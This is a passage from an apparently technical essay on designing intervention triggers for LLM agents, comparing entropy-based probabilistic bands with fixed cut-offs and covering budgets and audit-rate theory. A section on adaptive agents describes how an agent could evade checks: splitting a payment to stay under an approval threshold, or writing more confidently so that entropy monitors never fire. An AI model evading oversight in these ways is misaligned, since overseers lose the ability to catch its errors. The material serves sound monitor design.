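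Process steps and answer steps get separate curves because entropy distinguishes wrong steps from right ones better for answers. With Qwen3-8B, a random wrong answer step had higher entropy than a random right one 72% of the time. For process steps, the figure was only 62%, and chance would give 50%. An agent that is trying out several searches can be uncertain without doing anything wrong.

In the same data, the best possible cut-off for process steps flags wrong steps at a rate 20 percentage points higher than right ones, which could mean flagging 60% of the wrong steps and 40% of the right ones. For answer steps, the best possible gap is 38 points.

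A 50% error rate is also an arbitrary place to put the boundary. In the worked example for hard triggers, the costs and benefits of an intervention gave a cut-off at a 25% risk of failure. If the same numbers applied to wrong steps, the trigger should start at the entropy where 25% of steps are wrong. The general formula is

H = (ln(q/(1 − q)) − b) / w,

where q is the chosen error rate. With w = 5 and b = −1.8, an error rate of 25% corresponds to an entropy of 0.14. A trigger with that cut-off would fire much more often than one with a cut-off of 0.36.

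The boundary also depends on the mix of right and wrong steps in the training data. If the researchers had included twice as many right steps with the same spread of entropy, b would have fallen by ln 2, to about −2.49, and the boundary would have risen from 0.36 to 0.50. Yet the agent would have been just as uncertain and made the same mistakes. A designer should therefore fit the curve to the mix the agent will produce in use, or correct b for the difference.

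A smaller problem is that Zhang and colleagues use the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, which penalise large slopes. Step entropies often differ by only a few tenths, so the slope w must be fairly large to fit them, and with a few hundred examples the penalty can flatten the curve. When wrong steps are in the minority, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a higher entropy. Rescaling the entropies before the fit or switching off the penalty avoids this.

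These corrections help only if guidance is more useful at riskier steps, and the same is true of hard triggers. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty could identify failing runs, but no single signal reliably located the step where a correction would help.

The relationship between an agent's uncertainty and the benefit of intervening can even reverse from one model to another. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether extra computation helped agents more when their entropy was high. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the correlation between entropy and benefit was −0.33 with a Qwen3 model and +0.18 with Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The extra computation meant trying alternative actions, so the result may not carry over to advice. But making a trigger fire more often as entropy rises assumes that the correlation is positive.

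### Turning the boundary into a band

Another set of training runs would have given a somewhat different boundary. To estimate how different, ExpSeek uses the bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. It draws a new set of right steps at random from the original set, putting each step back after drawing it. The new set is the same size as the original, but some steps appear several times and others not at all. ExpSeek does the same for the wrong steps, then fits a new curve and records the boundary.

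After 1,000 repetitions, the algorithm sorts the boundaries and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% each. The remaining range is the 95% interval, which becomes the trigger band. The whole calculation takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

| Agent and type of step | Start of band | End of band | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, process | 0.314 | 0.413 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.032 |
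| Qwen3-32B, process | 0.877 | 1.384 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B, answer | 0.714 | 0.820 | 0.106 |

The two agents' bands are far apart, even though both models belong to the same family. A process step with entropy 0.6 would always trigger guidance for the 8B agent and never for the 32B agent, so a designer who changes the model has to fit the band again.

The 32B agent's process band is five times as wide as the 8B agent's. Entropy separates the 32B agent's right and wrong process steps less clearly, so its fitted curve is flatter. When a curve is flat, a small change in the data moves its 50% crossing point a long way.

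Even these widths are probably too small. The algorithm resamples single steps as if they were independent, although steps from the same run answer the same question and often share a mistake. It also keeps the numbers of right and wrong steps fixed, so the band leaves out uncertainty about their true proportion. Resampling whole questions would fix both problems.

### From the band to a decision

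While the agent works, ExpSeek computes the entropy of each step and compares it with the band for that type of step. If L is the start of the band and U the end, the chance of an intervention inside the band is

p = (H − L) / (U − L).

If the 8B agent's repeated search had an entropy of 0.36, the chance would be (0.36 − 0.314) / 0.099, or about 46%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and asks for guidance if it is below 0.46.

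An answer step with entropy 0.36 lies above its band, so it always triggers guidance. For an answer step with entropy 0.24, the chance of guidance is (0.24 − 0.225) / 0.032, or about 47%.

The 46% is the chance of an intervention, not the chance that the step is wrong. From the start of the band to the end, the chance of an intervention rises from 0 to 100%, while the chance that a process step is wrong rises only from 44% to 57% on the invented curve above.

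The one-step cooldown lowers the intervention rate. If every process step has an entropy of 0.36, the trigger takes 2.15 steps on average to fire and the next step is always free of guidance, so the agent gets a message every 3.15 steps on average. In general, with a constant chance p of firing and this cooldown, the agent gets a message at p / (1 + p) of all steps, which is 32% here. A designer can tune the band to a budget in the same way as a fixed cut-off, as long as the replayed trial runs include the random draws and the cooldown.

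The model that writes the guidance (the experience model) was Qwen3-235B in the main experiments. It reads the run so far and picks the three most relevant topics from a list, which has 17 topics for the 8B agent's process steps. It then reads the notes on past mistakes under those topics and adapts their advice to the current situation. Its prompt includes an instruction not to give the answer or any direct clue. The prompt also includes a warning that the current step may be correct and an instruction to use careful wording, which is sensible because the trigger fires at many correct steps.

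For a process step, the software adds the guidance to the search result or web page the agent is about to read. For an answer step, it holds back the answer and sends the agent the guidance instead. The agent can then revise its answer or keep searching. The experience model's prompt states that every question has an answer and that missing evidence only means the agent hasn't found it yet. That is true of these benchmarks, but elsewhere this assumption could keep an agent searching for an answer that doesn't exist.

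### What the guidance achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested ExpSeek on the remaining WebWalkerQA questions and on three benchmarks not used to build it: GAIA, SEAL-HARD and xbench-DeepSearch. They ran each test five times. Average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for the 8B agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the 32B agent. These averages count WebWalkerQA three times, once for each level of difficulty. Weighting the four benchmarks equally changes the gains from 9.3 and 7.5 points to 9.0 and 8.3.

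Training-Free GRPO and ReasoningBank, two earlier methods that place lessons from past runs in the prompt, raised the averages by at most 2.6 points. Guidance at answer steps alone added 6.8 points for the 8B agent and 3.4 for the 32B agent, while guidance at process steps alone added 4.4 and 3.0 points, respectively.

To find out how much the entropy trigger contributed, the researchers kept the experience model and tested two other triggers. One intervened whenever the one-step cooldown allowed. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, read the whole run after each step and decided whether the agent needed guidance. The table shows the results for the 8B agent.

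| Benchmark and trigger | Accuracy | Steps per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, no guidance | 29.1% | 4.5 | 67 s |
| GAIA, constant | 38.8% | 9.5 | 330 s |
| GAIA, Claude as judge | 39.5% | 8.6 | 371 s |
| GAIA, entropy | 36.9% | 5.8 | 128 s |
| xbench, no guidance | 25.6% | 3.3 | 51 s |
| xbench, constant | 36.4% | 8.5 | 300 s |
| xbench, Claude as judge | 36.6% | 7.4 | 315 s |
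| xbench, entropy | 37.2% | 5.7 | 144 s |

On GAIA, the entropy trigger improved accuracy by about three quarters as much as the judge did and added a fifth as much time. On xbench-DeepSearch, which has 100 questions, the three triggers' scores differed by less than one question. The reason to use the entropy trigger is therefore that it saves time. It fired at 32% of its checks on GAIA and 58% on xbench-DeepSearch.

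Claude, the judge, was hardly selective. It called for guidance at 93% of its checks on GAIA and 95% on xbench-DeepSearch, which makes this condition a more expensive version of constant intervention. A judge with a stricter prompt, or one better at identifying when guidance isn't needed, might have done as well with far fewer interruptions.

The content of the guidance mattered more than the choice among these triggers. Another test kept the entropy trigger but replaced the experience model with a search that found the most similar past mistake and gave the agent its stored advice unchanged. Accuracy fell to 30.9% on GAIA and 27.8% on xbench-DeepSearch, only about two points above the agent's accuracy without guidance.

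The experience model's size mattered less than one might expect. Even a model with 4 billion parameters raised the 32B agent's accuracy by 5.2 points on GAIA and 9.7 on xbench-DeepSearch, so the gains don't come only from a stronger model's help. The experience model also still helped substantially when the researchers removed its notes on past mistakes.

### Moving the band

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often ExpSeek intervened, using the 8B agent on GAIA. They shifted the bands by up to 0.15 in either direction, in increments of 0.05, and tried cooldowns of zero, one and two steps, for a total of 21 configurations. As the bands moved down, the runs quickly became longer, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. Accuracy reached 43.0% with about two interventions per question and barely improved beyond six interventions.

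The researchers conclude that small changes to the band do little harm. But a shift of 0.05 is half the width of the band for process steps and more than the full width for answer steps. Accuracy rose as the bands moved down, which suggests that the 50% boundary was too high for guidance that uses so few resources.

The 43.0% score calls for some caution. The standard configuration scored 36.9% on the same benchmark, and it can't have intervened much less often. It intervened at 32% of its checks in runs of 5.75 steps, which allows up to about 1.9 interventions per question. With such similar numbers of interventions, the six-point gap may come from their timing or from chance. Picking one of 21 configurations by its score on the test questions also favours those that scored well by chance.

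Guidance raised the entropy of process steps and lowered the entropy of answer steps. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the agent exploring more widely before it settles on an answer with more confidence. But the bands come from runs without guidance, so a message that raises the entropy of later process steps also makes further messages more likely. A designer can check for this by comparing the intervention rate in live runs with the rate predicted from the unguided runs.

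### A cut-off redrawn at every step

ExpSeek's rule is equivalent to a hard trigger with a random cut-off. Suppose the software draws a new cut-off before each process step, with every value between 0.314 and 0.413 equally likely, and triggers guidance if the step's entropy is above it. A step with entropy 0.36 triggers guidance if the cut-off is 0.35 but not if it is 0.38. Since 46% of the band lies below 0.36, that step has a 46% chance of triggering guidance, the same probability that ExpSeek's formula gives.

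A mixture of cut-offs can't separate right steps from wrong ones better than the best cut-off in the mixture, so the 20-percentage-point ceiling for the 8B agent's process steps also applies to the ramp.

The chance of guidance also depends on how often the software draws a random cut-off. If two process steps in a row have an entropy of 0.36, a fresh draw at each step gives a 71% chance that at least one triggers guidance. With a single draw for the whole run, the chance stays at 46% because both steps are compared with the same cut-off. Over five such steps, fresh draws raise the chance to 96%, so if an agent stays in the band, the randomness mostly delays guidance by a step or two.

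The straight line from 0 to 1 is also a simplification. The 1,000 bootstrap boundaries presumably cluster around the middle of the band. If they follow a bell curve, only about 18% of them lie below an entropy of 0.34, whereas the straight line gives a 26% chance there. Drawing the cut-off directly from the 1,000 boundaries would turn the ramp into an S-shaped curve.

In either form, the band describes uncertainty about where the boundary lies, which shrinks as the training data grow. Four times as many labelled steps would roughly halve the band. With a hundred times as many, the 8B agent's process band would be about 0.01 wide, and ExpSeek would practically be a hard trigger, even though the agent's uncertainty and the usefulness of the guidance had not changed. A designer who wants randomness for its own sake therefore has to set the width in some other way.

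Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in the 32B agent's wide process band: where entropy separates the steps poorly, the algorithm randomises its decisions "to avoid excessive intervention". But compared with a cut-off in the middle of the band, the ramp reduces interventions only when most of the steps in the band lie in its upper half. It removes interventions in the upper half and adds them in the lower half, so the total is the same if the steps are spread evenly. If 70 steps lie a quarter of the way across the band and 30 lie three quarters of the way across, the ramp intervenes at 40 of them on average and the cut-off at 30 (leaving the cooldown aside).

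### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues never compare the ramp with a single cut-off, so ExpSeek's gains can't be credited to randomness. They vary the experience model, its notes, the cooldown and the position of the bands, and they replace the trigger with constant intervention or with Claude. But all 21 configurations in their sweep keep the bands at their original width.

If anything, the results for answer steps suggest that randomness contributed little. The 8B agent's answer band is only 0.032 wide, so its trigger for answers is close to a fixed cut-off, yet guidance at answer steps alone produced 6.8 of the 9.3 points gained.

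ExpSeek also combines new timing with new content, so it is hard to tell how much good timing of any kind contributed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*. They kept the stored experience of four existing systems unchanged and let the agent choose when to consult it, which it did by writing a special marker in its reasoning. The agents tended to write the marker at steps where their entropy peaked.

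Zhao and colleagues compared the agent's own timing with a random trigger that made it consult the same experience about equally often. The agent's own timing did better by 0.7 to 11.7 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two systems and three benchmarks, so timing matters even when the content stays the same.

This random trigger ignored uncertainty, whereas ExpSeek's random draws affect only the steps inside the band. One could isolate the effect of those draws by running the 8B agent with the same experience model and fixed cut-offs in the middle of its bands, at 0.364 for process steps and 0.241 for answer steps. One would then shift the cut-offs slightly so that the number of interventions matched the number under the ramp.

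## Choosing between a fixed cut-off and a rising probability

Until someone runs that experiment, we can use arithmetic to estimate how much the choice is likely to matter. A cut-off is usually slightly better for giving hints to an agent that doesn't change. Randomness is useful when the designer wants to measure the effect of the hints, or when the agent could learn to avoid a predictable rule.

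### Frequency

Zhang and colleagues describe ExpSeek's ramp as a way to balance the number of interventions against the agent's autonomy. But as the last section showed, the ramp and a cut-off in the middle of the band fire equally often on average if the steps are spread evenly across the band. With 100 such steps, each fires about 50 times, so the agent makes about half of these decisions alone under either trigger. The ramp's total varies by about four from one set of draws to the next.

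With a cooldown, the ramp can leave an agent less autonomy than the cut-off does. Suppose an agent's entropy is constant within each run, and the runs' levels are spread evenly across the band. With a one-step cooldown, the midpoint cut-off sends a message at every second step in half of the runs and none in the other half, an average of 25% of steps. Under the ramp, a run with a constant chance p gets a message at p / (1 + p) of its steps, which averages 1 − ln 2, or 31%, over all values of p. The cooldown limits messages in the runs with the highest entropy, while the ramp adds messages to runs that would get none under the cut-off.

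A designer who wants to give the agent more autonomy should therefore move the band up. Raising it by a quarter of its width reduces the interventions at the original 100 steps from 50 to 25 with the cut-off and to 28 with the ramp.

### Targeting

The two triggers fire equally often but at different steps. Suppose the risk that a step is wrong rises steadily from 40% at the bottom of the band to 60% at the top, so that 50 of the 100 steps are wrong. The cut-off fires only in the upper half, where the average risk is 55%, and catches 27.5 errors. The ramp fires at some steps in the lower half instead and catches 26.7, compared with 25 for tossing a coin at every step.

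| Risk at the bottom and top of the band | Coin toss | Ramp | Midpoint cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 25 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| 20% and 80% | 25 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 0% and 100% | 25 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

In each row, the ramp keeps two thirds of the cut-off's advantage over the coin. When the signal is weak, that advantage is small, so the choice of trigger hardly matters. On the invented curve for ExpSeek's 8B agent, where the risk rises from 44% to 57% across the band, the ramp would miss about half an error more per 100 steps than the cut-off. With a better signal, the ramp's randomness leads to more missed errors, but ExpSeek's method also narrows the band, so fewer steps fall where the two triggers differ.

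*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) compares "deterministic" and "stochastic" rules for advising simulated teams, such as a police officer and a firefighter who must agree on which bridge to repair after a flood. The system infers from each member's movements what that member intends to do next. The deterministic rules use only the most likely combination of intentions. One stochastic rule also requires the system to be confident enough in that combination, and the other intervenes if the probability that the team needs advice exceeds 50%. Both stochastic rules are hard triggers because they apply a fixed cut-off to a probability, so the study doesn't test a fixed cut-off against a rising probability of intervention. Seo and colleagues found no clear winner among their rules and recommend choosing one by simulating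 the team in question.

### Persistence

A cut-off can leave an agent without help indefinitely. If the agent's entropy stays 40% of the way across the band, a cut-off in the middle never fires. The ramp has a 40% chance of firing at each step, so it has a 92% chance of firing at least once in five steps (1 − 0.6⁵), and the average wait is 2.5 steps. However, the ramp delays help for an agent 60% of the way across the band, which waits 1.7 steps on average, while the cut-off would help it at once.

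This is an advantage of the ramp over a plain cut-off, but a trigger can have it without randomness. The software can add up the ramp's values from step to step, fire whenever the total reaches 1 and carry over the remainder. At 0.4 per step, the totals are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the trigger fires at the third step and carries over 0.2. It fires again at the fifth. Without a cooldown, it fires as often as the random ramp does on average, and the same sequence of entropies always leads to the same decisions.

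A trigger can also be based on direct signs that the agent is stuck. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, built one for agents that run on Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning. The software counts how often the agent has taken the same action in the same observed situation. If Jev proposes that action in that situation a third time, a large language model takes over for up to two actions before Jev resumes control.

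Repetition was a very strong signal of failure. In MapReader, a set of navigation and retrieval tasks, Jev alone completed all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself this often, but only 3 of the other 64. With the trigger and help from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Jev completed 99% of the tasks. It completed 74% when nearly the same amount of help came at random times, although each random takeover lasted only one action. The length of the takeovers probably explains little of this gap, because in a separate test on 60 tasks with another helper, limiting loop-triggered takeovers to one action reduced successes only from 53 to 52.

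The cut-off still has to be in the right place. When Yu and colleagues waited for stronger evidence, letting the agent repeat itself once more before the takeover, the agent became harder to rescue. Successes on those 60 tasks fell from 53 to 47, and requests to the large model rose from 833 to 975.

Randomness doesn't solve the opposite problem, in which the signal rises and stays high. Once the signal is above the band, a ramp triggers an intervention at every step the cooldown allows. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* suggests triggering on how fast the signal rises and whether the rise is accelerating, instead of on the signal's level.

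Small chances also add up over a long run. A 5% chance of firing at each step interrupts 64% of 20-step runs, just as a fixed cut-off does if the score crosses it at 5% of steps. Interrupting at most 10% of those runs would require a chance of about 0.5% at each step. ExpSeek's ramp is exactly zero below the band. A smooth S-shaped curve, which a designer might prefer, never quite reaches zero, so it needs a floor below which the trigger never fires.

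A trigger with an 80% chance of firing at a dangerous step misses one such step in five. This may be acceptable if the trigger only gives the agent a hint, because it can fire at the next step instead. But if the missed step deletes a database, firing at the next step is too late. In a run with three such actions, the trigger has only a 51% chance of catching all three.

### Spending a budget

Suppose a trigger may fire on at most a share B of all steps. Let φ(s) be the probability of intervening in situation s, and Δ(s) the expected benefit of doing so. The overall benefit is the average of φ(s)Δ(s) across steps. Doubling φ(s) doubles both the situation's contribution to this average and the number of interventions it uses. Shifting interventions from situations with a lower benefit to those with a higher one therefore always raises the average. A designer can keep doing this until the probability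 is 1 in the best situations and 0 in the worst, which gives a cut-off on the expected benefit.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, write this down for a chess assistant that may replace some of a person's moves. They call φ the gating function and choose it to

maximise E[φ(s) · maxₐ Δ(s, a)] subject to E[φ(s)] ≤ B.

E is the average over positions in the person's games. Δ(s, a) is how much the expected result improves if the assistant plays move a in position s and the person plays the rest of the game alone. The formula allows any value of φ between 0 and 1, but Narayanan and colleagues used a plain threshold on the improvement in their simulations. Here software helps a person, but the formula works the same way when a supervisor helps an agent.

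The formula ignores the effect of each intervention on later positions. In simulated games, choosing moves by how well the person would continue from them worked better than choosing the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, as long as interventions were rare enough. This held for budgets of up to 50% of moves for weak players (rated 800), but only up to 5% for strong players (rated 2400). Designers who estimate the benefits from an agent's unassisted runs should be similarly careful with large budgets.

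Statisticians have a close parallel in the lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, state it for a test T(x) that can take any value between 0 and 1. Applied to an agent, T(x) is the chance of intervening at entropy x. The designer wants to catch as many wrong steps as possible while interrupting at most a share α of the right ones:

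maximise E₁[T(x)] subject to E₀[T(x)] ≤ α,

where E₁ is the average over wrong steps and E₀ the average over right ones. The solution depends on how much more common an entropy is among wrong steps than among right steps. Above some ratio k the trigger always fires, and below k it never does. If the ratio rises with entropy, this is a cut-off on entropy. Only at a ratio of exactly k may the best rule need a random draw.

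With a fine-grained score like entropy, almost no steps lie exactly on the boundary. Coarse scores are different. Suppose a critic model gives each step a score of 0, 1 or 2, with 20% of steps scoring 2 and 30% scoring 1, and the budget is 30% of steps. Firing at every 2 uses 20%, but firing at every 1 as well would use 50%. The best rule fires at every 2 and at one in three of the 1s. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, prove the equivalent result for a classifier that may decline to answer a limited share of cases. In their notation, the fraction at the boundary is

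(δ − δ₁) / (δ₂ − δ₁) = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 1/3,

where δ is the budget, δ₁ the share of cases that clearly qualify and δ₂ the share including those on the boundary. (As printed, their theorem applies this fraction to answering instead of abstaining. That would use 40% here, so the two seem to be swapped.)

To see what the random draws add, suppose an intervention gains 0.10 of a task at a score of 2 and 0.04 at a score of 1, and that 1,000 steps include 200 2s and 300 1s. Intervening only at the 2s gains 20 tasks, and adding a third of the 1s raises this to 24 with 300 interventions. A rising probability that intervenes at 75% of the 2s and half of the 1s also uses 300 interventions but gains only 21 tasks.

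Without randomness, the best all-or-nothing rule under a budget can ignore the steps where help is most valuable. If an intervention at a score of 1 were worth 0.08, firing only at the 1s would gain 24 tasks, against 20 for firing only at the 2s, because the 1s use more of the budget. With many groups, choosing where to intervene becomes the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best deterministic rule under a budget for expert help is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Allowing random decisions turns the task into a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. In practice, a designer can also split the tied steps with a second signal, or fire at every third one.

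Other kinds of limits lead to the same type of rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) considers a system that must keep its error rate below a target while answering as many cases as possible. Its rule is random only when a case's risk is exactly at the threshold. For decisions over many steps, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a 1996 theorem by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz. Under that theorem, if the starting point is fixed, there is one constraint, and rewards and costs have the same discount rate, some optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state. None of these results supports using intermediate probabilities over a wide range of risk.

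### Learning from the random draws

All of these calculations assume that the designer knows how much an intervention helps. A hard trigger intervenes at every step above the cut-off and at none below it, so the designer can estimate the effect from its log only near the cut-off, by comparing steps just above it with steps just below. Inside its band, a probabilistic trigger intervenes at some steps but not at others with the same entropy, which amounts to a small randomised experiment.

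The analysis has to account for the steps' different chances of getting a hint. Suppose a log contains 800 steps, each from a different run. Half had a 25% chance of a hint, and the other half had higher entropy and a 75% chance.

| Chance of a hint | Runs with a hint | Of these, successful | Runs without a hint | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 75 | 300 | 210 |
| 75% | 300 | 180 | 100 | 40 |

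Hints raised the success rate from 70% to 75% in the first row and from 40% to 60% in the second. The overall rates are nearly equal, at 64% with a hint and 62.5% without, because most of the hints went to the harder runs.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the totals by dividing each result by the chance of the decision that led to it. If D is 1 for a run with a hint and 0 for a run without one, Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p is the recorded chance of a hint, the estimated effect over n runs is

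(1/n) Σ [D·Y/p − (1 − D)·Y/(1 − p)].

For the runs with a hint, this gives 75/0.25 + 180/0.75 = 540 successes out of 800, or 67.5%. For the runs without a hint, it gives 210/0.75 + 40/0.25 = 440, or 55%. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, which is the average of the effects in the two rows. With real data the estimate also contains random error, but it is unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

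The theory of causation uses the same division. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) shows that dividing the observed probabilities by the action's probability given its causes predicts the effect of forcing that action. In most data, nobody knows all the causes, but with a random trigger the software computes the probability itself and only has to log it.

The division fails where the probability is zero. Below the band the agent never gets a hint, and above it the agent always does, so the log has no evidence on whether hints would help confident agents or whether very uncertain ones would manage alone. A cooldown also sets the probability of a hint to zero, so the analysis must leave out the steps it blocks. Near the ends of the band, the estimates become unstable because unlikely outcomes get large weights, such as 20 for a hint that had a 5% chance.

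When a run contains several random decisions, one can still estimate from the log what one hint achieves while the trigger continues as usual. Estimating how a different trigger would perform over the whole run is harder, because it means multiplying the chances of all the run's decisions. With ten decisions at 50% each, any particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so very few logged runs will match the sequence of interest. Randomising only one decision per run is easier.

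The chess study shows that real experiments can reveal what a model's predictions miss. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players and selected positions where their model predicted that its recommended move would beat Stockfish's by at least 20 percentage points. For each position, they randomly chose whether the player would continue from the player model's move, Stockfish's move or the recommended move. Over 600 games, the recommended moves beat Stockfish's by more than 35 points for the weakest players but had no advantage for the strongest, although the model had predicted roughly the same gap for everyone. Like the results from a trigger band, these apply only to the kind of position the researchers selected.

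A designer can also keep a fixed cut-off and reverse a small share of its decisions at random. In the earlier example, with g = 0.5, h = 0.1, c = 0.05 and risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the cut-off gains an average of 0.169 of a task per decision. Reversing 5% of decisions lowers this to 0.159 but provides evidence at every level of risk. That loss is reasonable when the intervention is a hint, but an approval rule should never be reversed in this way.

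### Agents that can adapt

In the cases so far, the agent does not react to the trigger, but an agent that gains from avoiding checks might change its behaviour to avoid setting it off. If company rules require approval for payments over $100, an agent could split a $180 payment into two of $90. If checks depend on entropy, training that penalises the agent after each check could teach it to write more confidently without making fewer mistakes.

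Economists study such situations as problems of deterrence. In 1968, Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. If an offender gains 1 unit by cheating and loses 5 if caught, a random check with a chance above 20% removes the incentive to cheat. The offender may know the chance of a check, but not which cases will be checked.

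Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this idea to two AI models. A solver answers questions and gains an extra reward Ω from a persuasive but wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to check the answer. If both always audit or never audit, and always or never cheat, at least one has a reason to change. Constant audits make the solver behave well, after which the auditor can save effort by stopping, after which cheating pays again. The only equilibrium is random on both sides:

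audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

rate of good behaviour = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The solver loses r_A − r_M if an audit finds a bad answer. The auditor gains r_catch for finding one, loses r_audit for every audit and loses r_fp for a false alarm. With Ω = 1 and r_A − r_M = 5, the audit rate is 20%. With r_catch = 10, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 2, the solver behaves well 75% of the time.

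Doubling the solver's loss halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves good behaviour at 75%, because the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards. Harsher penalties in this model therefore mostly reduce the auditor's work. The equilibrium is also generally unstable when both models learn gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. These adjustments reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment did not compare random checks with a fixed cut-off.

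A designer who can commit to an audit rate is in a stronger position, because code can keep auditing at that rate even when the agent behaves well. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case for people who apply for benefits or loans. In one example, an honest applicant with a low claim receives 1 and a false high claim yields 2, but an audit that exposes the lie reduces the applicant's payoff by 4. The expected payoff from lying is 2 − 4p, where p is the chance of an audit, so honesty is the better option once p exceeds 25%. At exactly 25% both options are equally good, and Das and colleagues assume that applicants then choose whatever is worst for the auditor, so the rate has to be slightly above 25%. With this kind of commitment, higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the auditor worse off.

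This argument supports random checks, but not making them more likely as the agent's uncertainty rises. The audit rate has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the penalty, and neither the gain nor the penalty depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent that cheats deliberately may be very confident. ExpSeek never intervenes when entropy is below its band, so an adaptive agent can avoid intervention just as it can with a fixed cut-off. Deterring cheating requires some chance of a check at every level of entropy, and a higher chance for actions where cheating would gain more.

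The quality of a check matters as much as its frequency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and finds a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular defect is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 69% over three. Inspecting 10 controls, or inspecting 8 with a method that never misses a defect, would raise the chance in a single audit to 40%.

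For many triggers, none of this matters. An agent with fixed weights and no memory can't learn from past checks, though it might work around a rule it can read in its instructions or the harness's code. It also has little reason to avoid helpful hints. Random checks deter cheating only if they have consequences, such as a change in training or the loss of access to a tool.

### Repeatability and accountability

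Hard triggers are easier to replay. If a run contains ten steps in the middle of a probabilistic trigger's band, replaying it with new random draws has about a 0.1% chance of producing the same ten decisions. A fault that appeared after a particular combination of hints may therefore be hard to reproduce.

Software can solve most of this problem by computing each random number from a secret key, the run's identifier and the step number. A replay then gives the same draws, and an agent without the key can't predict them. Using the same random numbers for two versions of a system also makes comparisons fairer. With separate random numbers, the versions' intervention counts over 100 steps spread across the band would typically differ by about six through chance alone.

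A reproducible draw is still a poor explanation for an individual decision. Suppose two customers ask for the same refund, with the same estimated risk of agent error. A rising probability of review might send one case to a person and let the other be approved immediately. The company can prove that the draw was fair, but it can't point to any difference between the customers. A fixed cut-off at 25% also treats cases at 24% and 26% differently, but it treats identical cases the same way, and anyone can argue about whether 25% is the right limit.

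Random checks are easier to defend if everyone knows about them in advance and they place little burden on the people they affect. For example, a company might announce that it reviews 2% of all refunds after payment. A random decision to skip the approval of a large payment is much harder to defend, especially if the payment turns out to be a mistake.

### Mixed designs

A system can use different triggers for different actions. The earlier cost calculation supports always requiring approval before a grave action, however uncertain the agent is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets this requirement according to the ratio of possible harm to the cost of review.

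Yu and colleagues' loop trigger shows why the choice of rule must come first. In a text-based cooking game, an agent can ruin an ingredient and lose immediately. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision, but Jev won only 83 when GPT-6-Astra stepped in after repeated actions. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. No cut-off on repetition could have prevented them, because a single mistake was enough to lose the game.

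Hints can follow a different rule. Above the band, or when the agent repeats itself, the trigger should always fire. Inside the band, a cut-off catches the most errors, but if the designer wants to learn whether hints help, a constant 50% chance gives more precise estimates than a rising probability because no result gets an extreme weight. With a weak signal, the constant chance catches only 1.7 fewer errors per 100 steps than the rising probability. Below the band, occasional random reviews after the run can discourage an adaptive agent from hiding its uncertainty.

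| Situation | Response | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Approval before the action | 100% |
| Entropy above the band, or a loop | Hint | 100% |
| Entropy inside the band | Hint | 50%, recorded |
| Entropy below the band | Review after the run | 2% |

Suppose this system handles 100 runs of 20 steps each. Of the 2,000 steps, 20 are irreversible actions, 99 are above the band or in a loop, 198 are inside the band and 1,683 are below it. There are 20 approval requests and about 198 hints, so the agent makes 89% of its decisions without intervention. About 34 steps get a later review, which doesn't interrupt the agent.

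The 198 random decisions are too few to measure a small effect. If about half of the runs succeed and the decisions are independent, distinguishing an improvement of five percentage points from chance takes around 1,600 decisions, about eight times as many. Decisions from the same run are not fully independent, so the number needed is higher. Once the designer knows where in the band hints help, they can replace the coin toss with a cut-off.

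## How the number of interventions affects performance and independence

The mixed design above interrupts an agent at about one step in nine. Whether that is too often depends on how each interruption affects the run. In one set of experiments, an accurate critic cut an agent's success rate by more than half. In another, about 80 seconds of human help per task raised the success rate from 10% to 82%.

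### An accurate critic that lowered scores

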